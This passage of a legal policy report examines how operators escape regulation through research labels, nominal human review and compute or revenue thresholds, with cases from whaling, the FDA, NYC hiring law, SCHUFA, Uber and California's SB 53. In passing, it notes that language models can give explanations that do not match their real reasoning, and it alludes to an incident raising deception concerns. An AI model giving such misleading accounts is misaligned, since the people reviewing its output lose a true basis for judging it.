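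In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty on 30 June 2019. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that members opposed to whaling had blocked any move towards sustainable catches. It said that from July 2019 Japan would hunt commercially in its territorial sea and exclusive economic zone, and would stop whaling in the Antarctic. The trade is now quite open. In August 2026 the company Kyodo Senpaku brought its 113-metre factory ship into Hakata port to encourage people there to eat whale meat, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026).

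The ruling ended JARPA II and probably led to the lower target that followed. Its effect on the number of whales killed is less clear. Japan had caught only 103 minke whales in 2012–13, and The Maritime Executive put the later hunt at about 300 whales a year.

Japan itself decided to end its Antarctic whaling, and money may have mattered as much as law. Experts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC* said that leaving the International Whaling Commission (IWC) saved Japan the cost of supporting the Antarctic hunt. The Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), a Japanese campaign group, also pointed to the expense of refurbishing worn-out equipment. But in leaving, Japan gave up its research permits and confined its whaling to its own waters, according to Global Voices' *Conservation groups claim victory as Japan leaves IWC and ends Antarctic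 whaling* (2019).

Leaving the IWC freed Japan from the moratorium that the court had enforced. Japan promised to calculate its catch limits by the IWC's method, but the treaty no longer obliges it to. The court's test had required Japan to justify calling the hunt research, but the test no longer applied once Japan withdrew its consent to the rules.

### Drugs sold for "research use only"

A company that sells drugs in the United States can't opt out of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) authority as Japan left the treaty, but it can claim that its product isn't a drug. Whether a product counts as a drug depends on its intended use. A chemical meant for laboratory experiments doesn't need the approval that a new medicine does, so if the FDA accepted a label reading "not for human consumption", the company could avoid the most expensive requirement in drug law.

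Sellers have used the research label on copies of GLP-1 drugs, the class of weight-loss and diabetes medicines that includes Ozempic. *FDA Turns Up the Heat on GLP-1 Dupes* (McDowell and Ferretti, 2026) reports that the FDA sent warning letters to seven companies over more than 20 products in early April 2026. Five of the seven had marketed their injections for research use only.

The FDA judges whether a product labeled for research is a drug by how the company sells it. A footnote in the FDA's letter of 17 June, *Wholesale Peptide* (2026), states that despite the words "RESEARCH USE ONLY", evidence including the seller's website showed that the products were drugs for human use. Kelley Drye's *FDA Turns Up The Heat On GLP 1 Dupes* (2026) describes companies that published dosing instructions and customer testimonials alongside the disclaimer. In another case, reported by PharmaNow (2026),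 the key evidence was a set of claims about bone health, metabolism and protection of the nervous system. For four earlier letters, the agency also read the sellers' social media pages, according to BioSpace's *FDA issues warning letters against GLP-1 sellers*.

The method takes little effort, because the seller has to advertise to the public and the FDA can read the advertisements. FDA officials reviewed one website from January to March before sending the *Gram Peptides* letter (2026) on 31 March. California's rewritten rules on self-driving cars let officials use a manufacturer's publicity in much the same way.

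But a warning letter is a first step, sent before any court has ruled, and it invites the company to correct the violation or send evidence that there wasn't one. The letters have not stopped the trade either. The FDA was still sending them to peptide sellers on 24 August 2026, when it issued *Royal Peptides LLC* (2026) and *TXP Innovations LLC dba Tex Peptides* (2026). The approach would also be weaker against a seller who made no health claims in public and relied on customers to learn the doses elsewhere.

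### Patents and *Madey v. Duke*

American judges created a defence to patent infringement for experimental use, and they have kept it very narrow. Its limits became clear in a dispute between Duke University and John Madey, a laser physicist who had moved his laboratory there from Stanford in 1989. Madey personally owned two patents covering some of the equipment. Duke later removed him as the laboratory's director, and he resigned. The university kept using the equipment, and Madey sued for infringement.

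In *Madey v. Duke University*, the trial court accepted that Duke's work was experimental and non-profit, and faulted Madey for failing to prove otherwise. In 2002 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed this. It held that Duke had to establish the experimental use defence, which covers only use "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". Anything that furthers the user's "legitimate business" falls outside the defence, even without any prospect of profit. A university's business includes educating students, and research also attracts grants and raises its standing. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply this narrower defence.

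Earlier cases had denied the defence to commercial work carried out in the "guise" of scientific inquiry, a rule aimed at false labels. *Madey* also excluded correctly labelled research, since almost everything a professional scientist does serves an employer's business. In an article named after the case, *Madey v. Duke University*, Cai concluded that the court had "practically eliminated" the defence for academic research. Saunders (2003) argued that it was wrong to treat university research as a business competing for prestige, students and grants.

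Weschler, in the *NYU Law Review*, recorded fears that the ruling would push research overseas, and noted that American universities had spent more than $30 billion on research and development in 2000. Those fears were predictions made soon after the ruling, and they don't show how much research it stopped. Earlier, when a court refused the defence to a company developing a generic drug, Congress gave companies a limited right to use patented inventions in preparing an application for drug approval.

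### What the tests cost honest researchers

In these decisions, the judges and officials compared the claim of research with what the operator had written or done, such as Japan's sampling plan, a seller's web page or Duke's pursuit of grants and licensing income. None of the decisions required proof of a hidden motive. The operator also had to support its claim once others challenged it. The Federal Circuit said this explicitly, and Owada complained that the whaling judgment had the same effect.

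To meet the whaling test, researchers need to record why they chose a sample size, whether a less harmful method would work, and what they changed when the work departed from the plan. Careful scientists already do much of this, but an honest project could fail because it was badly documented. The court acknowledged that Japan's lack of transparency did "not necessarily demonstrate" that its choices lacked scientific justification.

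The FDA's approach should burden a genuine laboratory supplier very little, because such a company has no reason to publish injection doses or weight-loss testimonials. *Madey* imposed the heaviest burden, because a university now needs a licence, or must risk a lawsuit, to use patented equipment in ordinary research, however honestly it describes the work. The AI Act's exemption for scientific research instead risks being too broad, since it does not clearly exclude commercial work.

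## When does human supervision take a system outside the rules?

An operator whose system is clearly not research may still be able to claim that a person makes the decisions and the system only helps. Laws on automated decisions mostly came from the worry that a machine might refuse someone a job or a loan without anybody looking at the case. That worry seems to go away if a person looks at the case and then decides, so lawmakers often made the absence of a person one of the conditions for the law to apply.

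But a person can be present and have almost no influence. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter approves the top 50 in ten minutes. The recruiter formally made the decision, but the applicant ranked 600th gets the same result as they would have without the recruiter. Yew and colleagues call this kind of reviewer a "human veneer". They note that the EU AI Act requires precautions that help people oversee high-risk systems properly, but that a company no longer has to take them if it successfully argues that its reviewer takes the system out of the Act's scope. Nothing in the Act then obliges the company to make the reviewer effective.

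### Four legal formulas

Laws differ in how much a person must contribute before the system leaves the rules.

| Law | When it applies | What takes a system out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A decision with serious effects rests "solely" on automated processing | A person with real influence on the decision |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | A tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision on hiring or promotion | Giving the tool's output no more weight than other criteria, and not letting it overrule them |
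| Privacy rules on automated decisions (California, from January 2027) | A system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the result |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado, from January 2027) | An output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Showing that the output did not materially influence the decision |

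Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The barristers' chambers Cloisters, in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, notes that the word "solely" has long been a concern. Read literally, it would let an employee end the protection with a single mouse click.

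New York City's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly, although the phrase appears to reach further because it includes tools that merely assist. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the first version of the law covered most such tools, and its drafters changed the scope late in the process.

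California's rules apply if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that, under the rules' definition of involvement, the reviewer must understand what the output means, weigh it against other relevant information, and be free to decide differently. The recruiter who approved 50 candidates in ten minutes would probably fail the second condition. A careful recruiter would meet all three, and the employer would then owe applicants none of the notices, opt-outs or appeals that the rules otherwise require.

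Colorado's test is how much the output mattered, regardless of who made the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, provided that it "materially influences" a decision in a field such as employment, lending or health care. To meet that standard, the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A tool that only summarises or organises information for a human reader falls outside the law, but a tool that produces a score that influences the outcome is not exempt just because a human reads it.

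If an employer gives an automated score the same weight as the scores from its human interviewers, the tool appears to fall outside New York City's Local Law 144, because its score doesn't outweigh the others. But the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, uses a nearly identical case as an example of what an employer must disclose to a rejected candidate.

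Companies know that this wording affects which systems the rules cover. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed policies covering only AI that is a "controlling" factor in a decision. Under that wording, Workday might argue that software that merely collates signals for a recruiter isn't covered. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) objected that Colorado's threshold is "significantly lower" than California's.

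### What employers disclosed under Local Law 144

New York City's law has been in force since July 2023, long enough for researchers to study it. Employers that use a covered hiring tool must have it independently audited for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and post a notice for applicants. The audits report an "impact ratio", a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

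Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents and record what a job applicant would experience. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor quoted by SHRM, called the law "absolutely toothless".

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have used one and concluded, correctly or not, that their recruiters had enough influence to keep it outside the definition. Still others may have known that the law covered them and ignored it. In each case, an outsider sees a careers page with no audit on it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them that a missing audit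 is evidence of neither compliance nor breach.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have produced results that even across groups, but an employer with a worse result also had a reason to decide that its tool was not covered, in which case the public would never see the audit.

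The number of published audits has grown slowly. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months and describes employers' discretion as "unfettered". Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit and, by early November 2024, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective" at enforcing the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to a compliance vendor's guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were potential breaches in a small group of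 companies, so they don't give a citywide rate. But they suggest that some of the silence Wright and colleagues recorded was unlawful, and that a more thorough reviewer could identify it.

The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A claim of human decision-making matters most for those employers. If the department looked mainly at public postings, it had little more information than the students did. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list limited proactive enforcement among the audit's findings and report that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

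Neither study shows how many employers added a reviewer, or reduced a tool's official weight, to escape the law. To find out, an investigator would have to compare hiring procedures from before and after July 2023, and the law doesn't require employers to publish those procedures.

### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

European judges have been more willing to question the claim that a person made the decision. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its customers, such as banks,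 made the actual decisions.

Article 22 and related provisions entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If SCHUFA was right that it made no decision, OQ could not count on getting this information from either company. SCHUFA had it but wouldn't have to disclose it, and the bank, which made the decision, generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

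The CJEU held that the score itself could be the decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The remaining condition was a serious effect on the person. On this point, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". Calculating a score falls under Article 22 where a bank "draws strongly" on it, so that it plays a "determining role" in granting credit. One reason the court gave was the risk of circumvention, since if the score were treated as only a preparatory step, the company that produced it would escape the rules even though it had effectively decided the loan application.

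This test depends on what happens after the machine produces its output, so adding a bank clerk who almost always follows the score does not take the system outside the rules. The outcome also depends heavily on the facts of each case. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court took its account of the banks' reliance on the score from the German court. If a lender regularly approved people with poor scores or rejected people with good ones, the scoring company would have grounds to argue that its score did not determine the outcome. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

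In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of Uber's human reviewers. Drivers had sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber's software had flagged them, but the company said employees in a specialist team made the final decisions. The court found that Article 22 applied because Uber had not shown the employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic. The court had little evidence of what the employees knew or how they assessed a case, and they had not spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the court also treated the use of fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles in allocating rides as automated decision-making, and ordered Ola to explain it.

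The Amsterdam court asked whether a person had a real influence on the result, and it required Uber to prove that someone did. This matters because a deactivated driver can't know how long an employee spent on the file. Unlike the SCHUFA test, however, this test can miss a company that improves its paperwork, trains its staff and schedules a call with each driver while the staff still follow the software every time. Judges would need to see the outcomes as well as the procedure to detect this.

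### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado has tried to assign the burden of proof in a similar way in its rules. The state's first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced it. A challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law beyond its start date of 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

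The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date. In August, his department proposed two ways of deciding when an output materially influences a decision. Both contained a presumption of influence that a company could rebut, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The interim draft of 6 October adopted the second, which the law firm blog Byte Back (2026) judged would make it easier for companies to escape the Act.

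The draft's presumption applies if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the individual and that output is "consistent with the outcome". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) writes that a company can then rebut the presumption by pointing to cut-offs it applies consistently, an independent review of substantial information, or other evidence recorded at the time.

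Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". He argues that it "penalizes accuracy" because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the tool's conclusion would trigger it. Suppose a tool and a reviewer are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will agree in 82% of cases even though neither influences the other. This supports Crenshaw's objection, because it shows that a single match between output and outcome is weak evidence of influence.

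Colorado still has a reason to keep the presumption, because the company knows what its reviewer read and when, and the applicant doesn't. Somebody has to bear the consequences of missing records, and the presumption places them on the party that could have kept the records. A better trigger might be the rate of agreement across many cases. In the example above, 82% agreement would be unremarkable, but a reviewer who agreed with the tool in 998 of 1,000 decisions would need to explain why. Crenshaw's preferred replacement would look at the reviewer's authority, understanding and independence, so it would have the same weakness as the Amsterdam test. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked the department in October for stronger rules.

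Colorado's law does not place especially heavy duties on the companies it covers. A company must tell people that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the technology's role. Under the August draft, the explanation also had to describe the role of any human reviewer, so the person best placed to dispute the company's account of its own supervision would have seen it. The person affected can then ask for "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the statute, the reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence, have authority to override the decision, and not "default to the system output". Good human review in Colorado is therefore mainly something that a covered company owes people, whereas in California it is a way to avoid being covered.

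### Clinical decision software

American medical law goes further than any of these formulas, because it exempts some software simply because a doctor could check it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain programs that advise health professionals are not medical devices, so they don't need FDA review. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them. A program that suggests an antibiotic could qualify if it displays the laboratory result and treatment guideline behind the suggestion, but a program that gives only an unexplained risk score could not.

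The exemption depends on whether a doctor is able to review the reasoning, and applies even if a busy doctor never does. Yew and colleagues cite other scholars' argument that companies can sometimes get around device regulation by placing a medical professional at the technology's output end. The review condition has also become harder to apply. A program based on a published guideline can show its reasoning in full, but one based on a large language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached the answer, so a doctor might review the explanation without learning the real basis.

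In guidance issued in 2022, the FDA read the exemption narrowly and generally expected exempt software to offer a range of options, because people tend to accept a single answer. It relaxed this in new guidance in January 2026, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. There is a sensible reason for the change, since adding poor options to a list helps nobody. But it also means the developer's judgement about what is clinically appropriate helps determine whether the FDA reviews the product.

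### Tesla's supervised driving software

Tesla sells its most advanced driving software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The car can steer, brake and navigate through city streets, but Tesla requires the driver to watch the road and classifies the software as driver assistance. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles exclude driver assistance, so customers can use the software on public roads without Tesla having to report each time they take over. In 2016, Uber compared its own test cars to Tesla's to justify trying to run them without a permit.

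Tesla has a better argument than Uber had. It sells its cars to the people who drive them, and it has told regulators that the feature is not designed to work without a driver. But Tesla has also long told the public that the same line of software will eventually drive unsupervised. California's rewritten definition of a test vehicle covers cars designed with that goal, even if a person is monitoring them, although the rule describes a monitor employed by the manufacturer rather than a customer.

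California has acted against Tesla's advertising but has not changed how it classifies the software. In 2022 the DMV accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and the DMV dropped the suspension. Adding "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving" had been part of the remedy. Drivers now get a more accurate description, but the software remains outside the permit rules, and its safety still depends on how well they pay attention. Federal crash-reporting orders still apply, because they also cover driver assistance.

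### Do human reviewers catch errors?

All these rules assume that a reviewer who can correct the machine will often do so. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt this.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) tested human supervision of AI in hiring by asking 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. When participants worked alone or with an unbiased system, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations even though they rated them as poor. The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's career was at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real hiring department. The direction of the effect is still a problem for Local Law 144, under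 which a participant's final choice could be enough to exempt such a tool from a bias audit.

Expertise does not reliably protect against faulty AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. One group saw sound advice from a language model, while the other saw advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in half the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but it tested the situation that the clinical software exemption relies on, in which a trained professional has the facts of the case and full authority to disagree.

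A person monitoring a self-driving car can fail by looking away, as the operator of Uber's test car did in 2018. Reliable software makes this more likely, because a driver who has had nothing to correct for weeks has little reason to expect an error.

### The case for supervision

Other evidence is more favourable. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to do better than either alone. This suggests that a reviewer is worth having when they know something the system doesn't. Uber's fraud software had no means of asking a driver about an odd-looking trip, but an employee who had telephoned the driver before deactivating the account might have learned that the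 trip had an innocent explanation.

A reviewer can also be questioned afterwards. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons, and a court can examine the recruiter as a witness. Even a reviewer who rarely overrules the system may prevent the most serious mistakes, if those are the ones that look wrong to an experienced person.

The best argument in Crenshaw's submission is about incentives. Careful human review costs money, and a company has less reason to pay for it if its duties are the same either way. A rule like California's, which lifts the duties when the review is real, rewards the company for that expense.

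The strength of that argument depends on whether anyone can tell careful reviewers from careless ones. California's three conditions and Colorado's definition of meaningful review describe a reviewer's knowledge, powers and procedure. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had the training, evidence and authority to meet most of those conditions, but they still missed many of the errors. Neither state's definition requires a company to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. A company could do so by adding known errors to the material they review, much as Qazi and colleagues did.

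## How do size thresholds and self-classification leave systems uncovered?

A size threshold depends on a number the developer already has, so officials can apply it without studying how people work, as they must to find out whether a recruiter really reviews a software ranking. Laws on the most powerful AI models set thresholds for training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and some also use the developer's revenue. For most other systems, size is a poor guide to risk, since even a small program can wrongly reject thousands of job applicants. For those systems, the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses and lets the provider decide, at least at first, whether its own system is high-risk.

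### The compute and revenue thresholds

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or other material modification by the developer. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents and publish certain information when they release a new frontier model. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

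An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million to spare smaller startups, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A later Assembly analysis reports that lawmakers raised the threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns. Because the threshold measures revenue, a startup with billions from investors but few sales has only the lighter duties, however powerful its model is. Splitting into subsidiaries doesn't help a company stay below the threshold, because affiliates' revenue counts.

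New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls the three a "de facto national framework." KPMG (2026) found the same $500 million threshold in all three, though only New York excludes accredited universities engaged in academic research. Illinois revived the idea of audits with a law, signed by its governor on 6 July 2026, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

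*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares the three laws and defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But the compute threshold that determines who must be transparent is itself a fixed rule and can also become outdated.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, a threshold ten times lower than California's. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. In California, a model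 below 10²⁶ FLOP does not count as a frontier model, regardless of its abilities.

### A worked example

Suppose that company A trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Later, either A or another company, B, trains it further.

| What happens | Total compute | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains the model | 8 × 10²⁵ | Not a frontier model | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| A trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | A frontier model | Still presumed to pose systemic risk |
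| B does that further training instead | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Apparently neither company is a frontier developer | B becomes the provider of the modified model |
| B uses only 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Apparently neither company is a frontier developer | A remains the only provider |

When A does all the work, California's rule on later training prevents it from staying below the threshold by calling the last part of training an update. The result is less certain when companies split the work. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. B has used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and A has used 8 × 10²⁵, so on a natural reading neither qualifies, even though the finished model took more than 10²⁶. No court has ruled on this question.

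The EU has a separate rule for modified models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it would take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model, but one that used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not.

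The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered a fine-tuned version of an already covered model if the fine-tuning passed a separate compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. It would have applied to companies that substantially retrain someone else's frontier model, but not to B in this example, because A's original model was too small to be covered.

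### How efficiency moves models below the line

A compute threshold is meant to identify models with dangerous abilities, but the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling as developers find better training methods and data. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that requires *C* operations today will require *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years.

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months. A company could then train a model as capable as the one that first worried lawmakers without reaching either compute threshold.

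The actual rate is hard to pin down and may have risen recently. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The figures measure each model's error in predicting text from OpenAI's own codebase after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so this is not a sevenfold rise in efficiency, and a company's own code is a narrow test. Still, the change makes forecasts based on the slower years less reliable.

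Rising compute budgets have the opposite effect. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in an article written with Google DeepMind staff that pretraining compute grows four to five times a year. As it grows, more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that are unremarkable by then. The threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. A fixed threshold can work for years if lawmakers want to watch only the few companies with the largest training runs, but if they want to cover every model that could help cause a catastrophe, the threshold has to fall as smaller training runs become able to produce dangerous abilities. SB 53 seems to need a falling threshold, because it defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage, which don't change when the leading models improve. A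 finding in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation.

### What a compute total leaves out

Even an up-to-date compute threshold would miss some of what makes a model capable. When the EU drafted its Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and according to Epoch AI, more of it fairly reliably produced a better model. Developers have since added methods that improve a model more per operation, such as reasoning training, which teaches it to work through problems in steps. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. o1 was probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute, yet it scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, partly because it also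 spent longer on each answer. Using the same extra compute for more pretraining would have made very little difference.

Another method is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Epoch AI found that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student, although much of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training. A developer could train a teacher above the compute threshold, keep it for internal use and release a student that falls below the threshold. Under SB 53, the teacher would still be a frontier model, but the student released to the public would not.

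The rules also differ on which compute they count. The EU counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, but President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, that compute came to about a quarter of the pretraining budget, an unusually high share. No rule that Epoch AI examined counted the compute used for reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. After release, customers can improve a model's performance without further training by adding tools such as web search.

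### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic confirmed that the gap between compute and capability had reached the leading models. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some far less. Models below that figure included some that advanced the state of the art. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, adds that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post citing McCandlish's own clarification, the total includes the later stages of training. The low figures therefore don't come from leaving those stages out.

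Anthropic did not say which models are above the threshold. In a reply to the LessWrong post, another user guessed that the largest, Mythos and Fable, are above it and several of the Opus models are below it. If that is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, but many of the models people use every day are not frontier models under SB 53. The company could then release one of these models without the transparency report the law requires for frontier models. Anthropic has voluntarily published safety reports on its models for years, so the public has probably lost little so far, but it now depends on the company choosing to keep publishing them for those models.

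The disclosure makes it more likely that Kyla Guru was using the legal term when she called one of Anthropic's models "non frontier" at the August hearing. McCandlish went further and said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had kept the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If he is right, at least one of OpenAI's models fell below the threshold, so the questions about injury and deception never applied to it. California has not confirmed his claim.

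This gap opened because training came to need less compute while the threshold in the statute stayed the same. Anthropic did not change its description of any model, so this does not look like relabelling. Its conduct since then also fits that reading. According to 凤凰网, the company called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do, and he called that reasonable.

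### Has anyone stayed below a line on purpose?

There is no public evidence that a company has limited a training run to escape one of these laws. The incentive is weak in the American states, because a developer that can afford a run of this size saves little by avoiding a transparency report, and the penalties are small beside its budget. Even in Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Greenberg Traurig. A weaker model could cost the company far more in lost sales.

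The temptation is greater near a threshold. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP could trim it by a tenth, lose very little capability and avoid the EU's presumption. That would be avoision, because the risk would stay much the same. If many companies did this, an investigator would expect to find a cluster of models just under 10²⁵ FLOP, or planning documents in which a run shrinks after a lawyer's advice. But leading developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't look for a cluster. Outside estimates can also be wrong enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, as Anthropic's announcement showed. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

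### Self-classification under Article 6(3)

The AI Act usually classifies a system as high-risk because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, credit and border control. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. The system must pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions.

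| Condition in Article 6(3) | An example that could qualify |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming job applications by department |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Polishing the style of a report that a teacher has written |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review | Checking whether a teacher's marks departed from their usual pattern |
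| It does preparatory work for an assessment | Translating documents for an official who will decide a case |

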